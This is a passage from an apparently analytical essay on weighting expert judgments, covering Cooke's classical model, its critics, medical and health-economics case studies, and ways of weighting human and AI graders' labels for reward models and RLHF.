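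None of the 26 AI graders in the Thai study received A's standard in writing, so their failure to reproduce it doesn't show that they couldn't apply it. The answers, scores and 1,164 examiner comments are public, so someone could test this by adding a sentence to the grading rule saying that an answer without the decisive provision has unusable reasoning, then running the same graders again. If the graders followed the sentence, a developer could represent each standard in the instructions instead of tuning a separate adapter for each panel.

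## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

In the Thai study, all three examiners' scores counted equally, and nobody could tell from the scores whether one examiner was usually a better judge than the others. Roger Cooke's classical model addresses this problem for questions that have factual answers by weighting experts according to their answers to test questions, called seed questions. Analysts and researchers have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, sea-level rise, food-borne disease and information security.

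The classical model deals with uncertain quantities, such as the share of patients who will recover after an operation. This does not establish whether it can also be used to weight the people or AI graders who label answers.

### How the model scores an expert

For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she believes the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. The numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she assigns probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The two middle intervals form her 90% range. She answers the seed questions and the questions of interest in the same form.

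The organisers then calculate two scores from the seed questions. Statistical accuracy tests her calibration by comparing how often the true values fell in each interval with how often they should have. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas:

```
I = Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k)
accuracy = 1 - F(2N · I)
```

Here s_k is the share of true values that fell in interval k, p_k is the probability she gave that interval, and N is the number of seed questions. The term I measures the mismatch between the shares and the probabilities, and is zero if they are identical. F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which turns the mismatch into a probability. An accuracy of 0.05 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would have about a 5% chance of doing at least this badly.

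The information score measures how narrow her ranges are:

```
information = average over questions of Σ p_k · ln(p_k / r_k)
```

For each seed question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. The share of that range that her interval k covers is r_k. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless her accuracy is below a cutoff α:

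```
weight ∝ accuracy · information    if accuracy ≥ α
weight = 0                         otherwise
```

The organisers score the combined forecast as if it were one more expert's, and set the cutoff α at the value that gives the highest product of its accuracy and information scores.

### What narrow ranges can make up for

Suppose four surgeons estimate the percentage complication rate at ten hospitals. The true rates are 10, 25, 38, 42, 48, 53, 57, 60, 63 and 90. All four surgeons give 50 as their middle number for every hospital, so they differ only in how sure they are. For simplicity, the overall range is 0 to 100 for every question.

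| Surgeon | 90% range | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 5 to 95 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Confident | 35 to 65 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Very confident | 45 to 55 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.76 | 0.000009 |

For the cautious surgeon, the mismatch I is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N gives 0.89, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.83. For the very confident surgeon, 2N · I is 27.3, and the accuracy is about 0.000005.

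The confident surgeon gets 57% of the weight and the cautious one 43%, so narrower ranges can make up for a moderately worse match. They can't make up for a very bad match. The very confident surgeon's information score is almost eight times the cautious surgeon's, but her accuracy is about 160,000 times lower. Halving the width of her ranges again would add only about 0.6 to her information score.

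The very cautious surgeon passes the accuracy test, because ten questions are too few to show that her ranges are too wide. She still gets no weight, since her numbers are no more informative than treating every value from 0 to 100 as equally likely.

The example also shows that a single answer can lower an accuracy score from 0.83 to 0.31, which is a weakness of the method. The cautious and confident surgeons' scores differ because one hospital's rate of 25 falls inside one surgeon's 90% range and outside the other's.

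### Combining the forecasts

The organisers take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the experts' numbers instead can produce a badly misleading forecast. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a forecast that spans about 0 to 11.

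Averaging experts' probability distributions can give a better best guess than averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

Across 570 such estimates, the error of the plain average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distribution's median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted distribution's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them into a distribution. Performance weights reduced the error by about another 12%. Cooke and colleagues don't describe setting any questions aside for this comparison, so the weights were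 probably tested on the same questions used to calculate them, which would favor them.

### Whether the weights help on new questions

Most experts fail the accuracy test. Of 516 experts in 49 studies carried out since 2006, only 133 passed at the 5% level (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*). About 490 would have passed if all had been well calibrated. Most panels had at least one or two experts who passed, so finding them could be worthwhile.

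The best check would be to wait for the answers to the questions of interest, but organisers usually turn to experts because those answers are unavailable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) therefore splits the seed questions. For a study with ten seed questions, it sets the weights on eight, tests the combined forecast on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. It then compares the forecast's average score, which is accuracy multiplied by information, with the average score for equal weights.

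Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42, which would happen by chance about one time in five million.

The gain came from narrower ranges. Average accuracy on the test questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Cooke and colleagues consider this loss modest, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which the group equates with halving the width of the 90% range.

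A test on two questions can barely measure accuracy. If both true values fall inside the 90% range but on opposite sides of the median, the score is 0.94. If they fall on the same side, it is 0.36, although neither result is evidence of a bad forecast. Whether narrower ranges are worth some loss of accuracy also depends on the decision. A hospital planning bed numbers might prefer the narrower forecast, while a regulator setting a maximum dose might care more about how often the truth falls outside the range.

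Results also varied widely around the average. In a panel on flight-crew errors, the product for performance weights was 7.5 times the product for equal weights. In a panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, it was 0.44 times, the worst result of the 33, even though performance weights had done better than equal weights on the full set of seed questions.

The test also does not validate a particular panel's weights. Cooke and colleagues describe an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Across different sets of 13 questions used to set the weights, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had all the weight with some sets and none with others.

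### The critics and Cooke's replies

Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and it uses the same score that the classical model is designed to maximise. Critics have tested the model in other ways, but Colson and Cooke, who describe those tests, have a stake in the model.

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights did better on questions that hadn't been used to set them. In 2008 he left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the forecast on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then applied this method across 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

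Cooke replies that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the test leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for tails falls to 32%, and the test scores it on the missing tail. Leaving out a head lowers the forecast for heads in the same way, so the forecast always moves away from the result it is scored on. Over ten tosses, this makes the forecasts look about 100 times less likely to be right than a constant 50%.

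The bias is real, and Colson and Cooke also report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software. But the coin example shows how unstable the weights can be. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing one seed question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. Leaving out 20% of the questions makes the test fairer, but it doesn't make the weights in an actual study more stable.

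In 2018, Robert Winkler and colleagues raised the more basic doubt that differences between experts may be mostly noise. An expert might do badly because she is tired, or well because the seed questions happen to suit her. To test this, Cooke and colleagues scrambled each panel by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among its experts, so that every scrambled expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

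If differences between experts were only noise, the scrambled panels would be about as accurate as the real ones. If a few experts are consistently good, scrambling will mix their answers with bad ones and lower the panel's average accuracy. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the scrambled panels. Noise alone would produce about two or three such studies.

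This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty, at least within one set of questions. But ten questions may be too few to identify the best experts, and an expert who does well on the seed questions may do less well on the questions of interest. The evidence therefore doesn't refute the assumption that equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. They also estimate that differences between experts could be noise in about a fifth of panels.

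### When the seed questions share a cause

The accuracy formula assumes that the seed questions are independent. Organisers often ask about the same quantity in several places or years, so a single surprise can affect many answers. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An expert who didn't foresee a worldwide surge could be wrong on all eight for that one reason, but the formula would count eight separate errors.

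Calleo's correction, published in October 2026, estimates how many independent questions the set is equivalent to and uses that number in place of N. If the ten hospitals in the earlier example were equivalent to only 6.7 independent questions, the cautious surgeon's accuracy would rise from 0.83 to 0.90, the confident surgeon's from 0.31 to 0.50 and the very confident surgeon's from 0.000005 to 0.0004. Their order would stay the same, but the confident surgeon's share of the weight would grow from 57% to 66%, because there would be less evidence against her and her narrower ranges would count for more.

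Calleo also proposes more exact versions that simulate dependent questions instead of adjusting N. In simulations with ten strongly related questions, the uncorrected test failed up to 14% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. With 100 such questions, it failed up to 68%, because additional related questions add much less evidence than the formula assumes.

Dependence between seed questions can explain only part of the poor results in real panels. In 45 published studies with 453 experts, 75% of the experts failed the uncorrected test, and 53% would still have failed if the seed questions in every study had counted as half as many. Halving the number also moved more than 5% of the weight in 44% of the studies, but it changed which expert had the most weight in only 9%.

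If every true value is higher than an expert expected, even the corrected score for one set of answers can't fully separate a shared surprise from the expert's own bias. In the reanalysis of three social-science studies, the 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones, but this estimate depended on assumptions about how the questions were related. Corrected scores didn't improve the combined forecast in Calleo's simulations. They gave slightly more weight to poorly calibrated experts because the correction weakened the evidence against them.

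In the simulations, uncorrected performance weights without a cutoff reduced the error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. But with the cutoff chosen in the usual way, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the results ranged from 6% better than equal weights to 1% worse. Calleo adds that random splits of related seed questions favour experts who happened to be right about a shared surprise, so the result in 42 of 49 studies may overstate the benefit of performance weights.

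### Eight surgeons and an operation without good data

*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* (Colson, Adhikari and colleagues, 2015) uses the classical model to estimate how often women remain disabled after treatment for obstetric fistula. An obstetric fistula is a hole between the vagina and the bladder or rectum, usually caused by a long obstructed labour without emergency care. It leaves women incontinent, and many are shunned. Surgery can repair it. The researchers used expert judgement because patients often live far from the hospital and are hard to follow up, and because a randomised trial that assigned some women to worse care would be unethical.

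They interviewed eight surgeons at a conference in Dhaka in November 2012. Each had performed more than 500 operations and trained other surgeons. The ten seed questions covered topics such as how common fistula is in different populations. The 23 questions of interest concerned five types of patient. For each type, the surgeons estimated how many of 1,000 women would have a long-term disability if treated in a rich country, in a specialist fistula centre in a poor country, in a district hospital that saw few such cases, or not at all. For one type, they also estimated deaths. The surgeons gave five numbers for each question instead of three, which makes six intervals, but the method was otherwise the same.

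Performance weights produced a lower middle estimate of disability or death than equal weights on all 23 questions, and a narrower 90% range on 21. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights raised accuracy on the seed questions from 0.06 to 0.12 and information from 0.62 to 1.31. The surgeon with the highest product of the two scores had an accuracy of only 0.01, so even that surgeon would have failed the 5% test. Performance weights still did better, by a factor of 1.43, when Colson and Cooke split the seed questions.

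The surgeons disagreed about district hospitals when asked about a 22-year-old woman with a small fistula and nerve damage in both feet. Some thought a district hospital would have what it needed to treat her, so disability would be uncommon, while others thought its doctors would be too unskilled to prevent disability. A good follow-up study could settle this factual disagreement, so it is the kind of dispute performance weights are meant for.

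The weighted forecast showed little difference between district hospitals and specialist centres for this patient, which suggests that the more optimistic surgeons had most of the weight. Colson and colleagues conclude that district hospitals might treat relatively simple cases like hers. But the surgeons earned their weights by answering questions about the epidemiology of fistula, and a surgeon could know that subject well and still be wrong about the skills of district doctors. A health ministry would need to know that the panel was divided before acting on the forecast, and a single estimate with a range wouldn't show that.

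Performance weights also can't correct a gap in experience that all the experts share. These surgeons worked mainly in specialist centres, so they saw few patients from district hospitals and none who went untreated. Their weighted middle estimates of the success rate in specialist centres were 98.9% to 99.7%, while in published studies an average of 70% of women had no incontinence after surgery. Colson and colleagues explain that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the published studies include repeat operations, which succeed less often, and rarely follow women for long. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest the surgeons may have been too optimistic.

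### When one expert gets all the weight

In *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) asked panels in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom how common antibiotic-resistant infections would be in 2018, 2021 and 2026. Each panel had four to six experts, who also answered ten test questions based on European surveillance data.

In France and Italy, one expert received all the weight, as happens in about a third of uses of the classical model, so the official forecast for each country was one person's opinion. In Spain, no expert passed the accuracy test, and the combined forecast also failed it, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Without seed questions, an organiser using equal weights would have had no warning that the Spanish forecast was unreliable, so the questions are useful even to someone who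 decides not to use the performance weights.

The experts also knew things that the statistical forecasts couldn't take into account. In Italy, the share of *Klebsiella* infections resistant to carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, rose from 1.3% in 2009 to 26.7% in 2011. One statistical model projected almost complete resistance by 2026, and another gave a 50% uncertainty interval of 0% to 100%. The experts thought hospitals would respond with better infection control, so the rate might level off. Once surveillance data for 2026 are available, researchers can test the weights directly on the questions of interest, which is rarely possible.

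### Why health economists often keep equal weights

Health economists use expert estimates to fill gaps in models of whether a treatment is worth its cost. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Soares, Sharples and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies that did this. Only four gave experts unequal weights in their main analysis, and one of those also reported results with equal weights. In most of the other studies that explained their choice, the researchers saw too little justification for unequal weights, or no clear way to set them.

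Good seed questions are hard to find in clinical medicine because the answer has to be reliable and relevant, but a specialist mustn't already know it. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, describe a study in which researchers kept weighting experts equally after four seed questions led to very different combined forecasts. In another study, seed questions would have left only two of 18 experts with any weight.

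Doctors' limited time is another obstacle. Grigore and colleagues invited 27 urologists and oncologists to answer questions about prostate cancer, but only six completed the task. Among those who took part, the median time from invitation to interview was 98 days. The researchers included only one seed question to spare them effort, which is far too few to measure anyone's calibration.

Losing 16 of 18 experts would not surprise Cooke, since about three-quarters of experts fail the accuracy test. It troubles health economists because they often recruit a panel to reflect differences between patients. Soares and colleagues found that many studies chose doctors from different regions and types of hospital for this reason. A rural doctor and a city doctor may each be right about their own patients. If the seed question has one national answer, the weight will go to the doctor whose patients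 are closer to the national average, and the forecast will lose information about the other doctor's patients. Asking separate questions about rural and urban patients would be better than either kind of weighting.

### Methods that work through discussion

Other methods have experts learn from one another. In the Delphi method, experts usually answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They never have to meet, so a senior colleague has less chance to dominate. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts give their own estimates and then meet to discuss them with a facilitator. They try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines the two. Experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise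 them privately, and the organisers average the results. Organisers can add seed questions to Delphi or IDEA to score the participants.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson compared two of these approaches while planning a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease (*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, 2020). Three specialists answered ten seed questions alone and then again as a group using SHELF. The classical model's middle estimates were closest to the truth, with an average squared error of 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights. SHELF did best on two other scores, which also take the experts' stated uncertainty into account. Neither result is conclusive with only three experts and ten questions, and SHELF had an advantage because the experts were answering for a second time.

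On four of the seed questions, which asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage, one specialist's answers were far from those of the other two. The classical model gave this specialist no weight and the others 52% and 48%. Without those four questions, this specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%. The three specialists' views on these questions moved closer together during the SHELF meeting, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the change of scale may have caused the original difference. If so, the classical model scored a misunderstanding as poor judgment, and discussion was enough to correct it.

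Discussion also has risks. The SHELF forecasts tended to be narrower than the others, which could mean that the specialists had learned from one another or had become overconfident as a group. Agreement can also hide a split like the one among the fistula surgeons. Williams and colleagues note that when a panel can't agree, each camp can produce its own forecast. Decision-makers can then see what each camp expects and check whether the difference would change their decision.

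## Applying calibration weights to labels and AI graders

Cooke's classical model works with any source that can state probabilities, including language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, July 2026) used seed questions to decide how much to trust each model in a panel.

The models gave a probability for every option in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. In each subject, Zheng and Zhang used 20% of the questions to set the weights and the other 80% to test the combined answers. They repeated this with five random splits.

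### A softer version of Cooke's weights

The weight of model i in subject c comes from its average log score on the seed questions:

```
score(i, c)  = average of ln(probability that model i gave the right answer)
weight(i, c) = exp(τ · score(i, c)) / Σ_m exp(τ · score(m, c))
```

The sum runs over all the models, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers. Zheng and Zhang set τ to 1, which makes each weight proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right answers.

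Suppose two models each get three of four seed questions right. The overconfident model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, while the cautious one gives them 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. Their geometric means are 0.31 and 0.51, so the cautious model gets 62% of the weight. Counting only right answers would give the models equal weight.

Zheng and Zhang call this Cooke weighting, but it penalizes low-scoring models much less than Cooke's own method does. It uses a single log score instead of his separate scores for statistical accuracy and information, and it has no cutoff, so every model keeps some weight. Cooke's weights also become more extreme with more seed questions, because his accuracy score falls steeply as evidence of poor calibration builds up, whereas an average log score doesn't fall just because there are more questions.

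### What the weights gained

One panel had three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The other added four models, most of them clearly weaker. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Panel and test | Weighted | Majority vote | Equal weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, MMLU | 94.04 | 94.19 | 93.86 | 93.75 |
| Three models, MMLU-Pro | 88.03 | 86.99 | 86.02 | 87.77 |
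| Seven models, MMLU | 94.27 | 92.27 | 92.10 | 93.62 |
| Seven models, MMLU-Pro | 87.78 | 84.22 | 83.81 | 87.97 |

Weighting barely mattered on MMLU with three similar models, but with seven unequal models it beat majority vote by 2.0 points on MMLU and 3.6 on MMLU-Pro. Most of that gain came from limiting the harm done by the weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, adding them lowered the majority vote's accuracy by almost 3 points, while the weighted panel stayed about level with Claude alone. A developer could have done about as well on MMLU-Pro by using the seed questions to pick the best model and running only that one.

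Moderate weights were enough to do this. Judging by the seven models' average log scores on the MMLU-Pro test questions, Claude would get about 24% of the weight and the weakest model about 8%, compared with 14% each under equal weights.

Zheng and Zhang also counted overconfident errors, which are wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence. On MMLU-Pro, the weighted panel of seven made these errors on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude and 5.0% for majority vote. The rate was also 1.8% with equal weights, so the improvement came from averaging probabilities, not from the weights.

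Averaging also made the panel underconfident, although the method was meant to reward good calibration. The gap between the panel's stated confidence and its accuracy averaged 17 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 14 for Claude alone and 7 for the vote shares in a majority vote. If a developer used the panel's probabilities as labels, some of the uncertainty in them would come from the averaging rather than the questions.

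### Panels with deliberately bad members

Zheng and Zhang then added artificial members that gave random probabilities, confidently chose a wrong answer, or always chose the same option. As the share of bad members grew, majority vote lost accuracy quickly, while the weighted panel held up best. It did only modestly better than a simpler method that gave each model one weight for all subjects, because the artificial members were bad at every subject.

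Weights by subject helped more when a member's reliability varied between subjects. In one panel, five artificial models that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics outnumbered three real ones. On the economics questions, majority vote got 71.6% right, a single weight per model 84.7% and weights by subject 88.9%. In another panel, the five artificial members were each accurate in one subject and unreliable in the others. Weights by subject got 96.4% of that panel's economics questions right, compared with 91.7% for majority vote.

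However, weights by subject need enough seed questions to beat a single weight per model. On MMLU-Pro with the seven real models, weights by subject scored 85.9% with five seed questions per subject, compared with 86.5% for the single weight. With fifty per subject, they scored 87.4%, compared with 86.8%.

The artificial members made independent or obvious mistakes, which is the easiest case for weighting. Real AI graders often make the same mistakes as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested weights based on known answers on nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The weights raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and no set of weights can correct a unanimous error. In medical grading, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that when one automated grader made an error on HealthBench,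 three language models repeated it in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors.

Every question in Zheng and Zhang's experiment had a known answer, and they didn't train a model on the panel's output. Their results therefore support weighting as a way to combine answers to factual questions, but they don't show whether a reward built this way would remain reliable during training or how it would work in a dispute over values.

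### What experts would have to do differently

To score an expert's calibration, a developer would have to ask the expert for a probability instead of a preference label, such as an 80% chance that answer A is correct. Using probabilities could change the result even before any weighting. Suppose two reviewers are 60% sure of A and a third is 90% sure of B. A majority vote goes to A, but the average probability for A is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3, or 43%, so B is ahead.

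The seed cases also need outcomes, such as a biopsy result that can settle which of two diagnoses was right, or a court record that can settle whether a cited case exists. If the answer key is instead another panel's opinion, the weights measure agreement with that panel. Data vendors already test annotators with "golden questions", but these don't always have independent answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a way to generate them automatically for preference data. The method can use an existing reward model, so an expert might fail a question because the reward model's answer is wrong.

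The weights may also hold only within a specialty. A cardiologist who reads heart tracings well may be a poor judge of advice on skin rashes. A hospital with ten specialties would need 500 seed cases with reliable outcomes, at fifty per specialty. Each expert would have to answer the fifty in her own field before her labels could be weighted.

Once the weights exist, using them is easy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each label's loss by a weight:

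```
loss = Σ w_i · (loss on label i)
```

That proposal would weight annotators by whether they answer consistently and whether rewording a question changes their answers. Consistency is easier to measure than calibration because it doesn't require known outcomes, but an expert can be consistently wrong.

### When one reviewer should outvote two

Suppose three cardiologists compare two chatbot answers about a heart tracing from a man with chest pain. Answer A calls the tracing a harmless variant and tells him to see his doctor that week. Answer B warns that an artery may be blocked and tells him to go to hospital. Two of the cardiologists prefer A and one prefers B.

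With equal weights, A's share is 2/3, and a reward model that fits this share scores A 0.69 higher than B, as in the example of the child's fever. If the two who prefer A have weights of 0.1 each and the third has 0.8, A's share falls to 0.2 and the gap becomes ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so B scores higher. The final step of RLHF can then magnify this gap. With the penalty λ at 0.1, the ideal trained model's odds of giving B over A would be about a million times what they were before that step.

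A developer could calculate weights like these from old tracings with five possible diagnoses each, where later tests showed which diagnosis was right. Suppose the lone reviewer gave the right diagnosis a probability of 0.8 on average (using the geometric mean), and her two colleagues each gave it 0.4. With τ = 1, her weight is 0.5 and theirs are 0.25 each, so she ties with them. With τ = 3, her weight is 0.8 and theirs are 0.1 each, so she overrules them. Zheng and Zhang found that moderate values of τ improved accuracy but that very large ones concentrated the weight too much. The developer would need further cases with known outcomes to choose a value.

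Reversing the verdict is right if the dispute is about what the tracing shows, because an examination of the artery could settle that dispute and the seed cases tested the same skill.

Suppose three psychiatrists are weighted by how well they predicted patients' diagnoses, and they disagree over whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI. The same weights would turn one psychiatrist's standard into an 80% preference, giving her four times the say of her two colleagues combined. Her skill at diagnosis doesn't justify that, and no later test could show that she was right about disclosure.

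Many labels mix the two kinds of question. The cardiologists might all put the chance of a blocked artery at 5% and still disagree about whether 5% justifies a night in hospital. A developer could ask for the probability and the recommendation separately, then apply performance weights only to the probability.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a philosophical basis for this separation. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding which role applies to each. Expertise matters when annotators supply evidence about facts. Their authority, however, depends on whom they represent, so a developer shouldn't screen annotators in that role with answer keys or by how much they agree. On this view, a doctor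 with a strong diagnostic record should get more weight on questions of diagnosis but not on questions of values. Giving three doctors equal votes on values wouldn't by itself make the outcome legitimate either, because they wouldn't represent their patients.

### Weighting raters by agreement

Most developers have no outcomes to score experts against. A common alternative is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together:

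1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each rater, estimate how often she gives each verdict when the truth is "safe" and when it is "unsafe".
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth, case by case.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The recalculation multiplies the evidence from all the raters:

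```
P(truth = t) ∝ (share of cases with truth t) · Π_j C_j(t, v_j)
```

Here v_j is rater j's verdict and C_j(t, v_j) is the estimated probability that she gives that verdict when the truth is t. This weighting works well against carelessness, because a rater who clicks at random will often disagree with everyone else, and her verdicts soon count for very little.

It fails when the majority shares a mistake. Suppose three doctors mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. On 80 they all agree and are right. The other 20 depend on a guideline that has changed, and only Doctor Z knows about the change:

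| | Accuracy according to Dawid and Skene's method | Accuracy according to patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors X and Y | 100% | 80% |
| Doctor Z | 80% | 100% |

X and Y appear perfect under the method's first guess, and no labels contradict that guess, so the method stops there. Seed questions about the new guideline would reverse the doctors' ranking. When the disagreement is about values, the method similarly treats the minority's standard as a high error rate.

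Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related techniques, all of which train a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They estimated the better answer in each pair, dropped the ties, and weighted the remaining pairs by how much the reliable annotators agreed. A unanimous pair got a weight of 0.88, and an evenly split pair got 0.5.

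On Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI grader compares answers to difficult requests, this method raised scores in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. For Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on the MultiPref dataset, the score rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of that gain came from estimating reliability, since the score was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the agreement weights.

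Part of the method's effect was to remove disputed cases, as the share of MultiPref pairs dropped as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Dropping these pairs may be sensible for everyday requests, but in medicine they could be the ones a safety team most needs to see. Some annotators also received very low reliability scores because they had labelled only a few pairs, which could happen to a busy specialist too.

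Small datasets are a more general problem for Dawid and Skene's method, which has to estimate 25 probabilities for each rater on a five-point scale. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared ways of combining five AI graders' scores for news summaries, measured by rank correlation with human ratings. With 1,600 summaries, Dawid and Skene's method reached 0.555 and a plain average 0.521. With 50 summaries, they reached 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's method estimates only five numbers per grader, one for how closely its scores follow quality and four for how it uses the scale, and it reached 0.550 with 50 summaries. But it also estimates each grader's reliability from the scores alone, so it too could give too little weight to a lone grader that was right.

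The method can also lower accuracy when raters' errors are correlated. With the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. This again requires some cases with reliable answers, though fewer than scoring every expert would.

Another approach weights comparisons instead of people. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves a label at full weight if it matches the preference of the model being trained, and adjusts only labels that conflict with that preference. The method performed well when researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels. But a label also conflicts with the model's preference when an expert is correcting the model's mistake, so in a specialist field the method might discount the most useful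 labels.

### Keeping the split

When experts disagree for principled reasons, a developer may want to record the disagreement instead of deciding who is right. The simplest way is to train on the proportion of votes, so that a two-to-one split becomes a label of 2/3. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model can express such a label only by narrowing the gap between the two answers' scores, so its scores don't distinguish a split among experts from agreement that the answers are about equally good.

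Fang and colleagues instead train a reward model to output an average score r and a spread s for each answer. The probability that people prefer A is then

```
P(A over B) = Φ( (r_A - r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities the same. To fix the scale, the method also uses labels for whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the low bar is 0 and the high bar is 1. If 84% of raters would put an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one, its average is 1 and its spread about 1. If the figures are 98% and 50%, the average is still 1 but the spread is only about 0.5, so raters are less divided.

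Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better trained models on four datasets with divided preferences. However, other reward models or AI graders supplied the labels for the two bars, so the estimated spread depends partly on those models' outputs. A single average and spread also can't show that opinion is split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the distribution of scores to have several peaks, which appeared more often for answers whose human ratings were more divided. A developer could infer from two peaks that there may be two standards, but not what they are.

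Separate reward models go further, because each one can favor a different answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of them so that the share scoring answer A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The method trains the first model on the vote proportions and each later one on the remaining error, adjusting the models' weights in the ensemble after each addition.

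If two-thirds of annotators prefer A, a reward model that simply picks A has a squared error of (1/3)², or 0.11. Three equally weighted reward models have no error if two of them pick A. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model that picks one side could achieve. A single model that gave A a probability of 2/3 would also have no error in this example, but a set lets a developer train a different language model on each reward and show a user the range of answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest picking one answer at random for creative work, but showing the range would suit a medical or legal question better.

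The reward models in such a set may not match real schools of thought, because Halpern and colleagues don't use annotators' identities and many different mixtures of views can produce the same vote shares. With a panel of known experts, a developer could instead train one reward model for each declared outlook, if there were enough labels for each.

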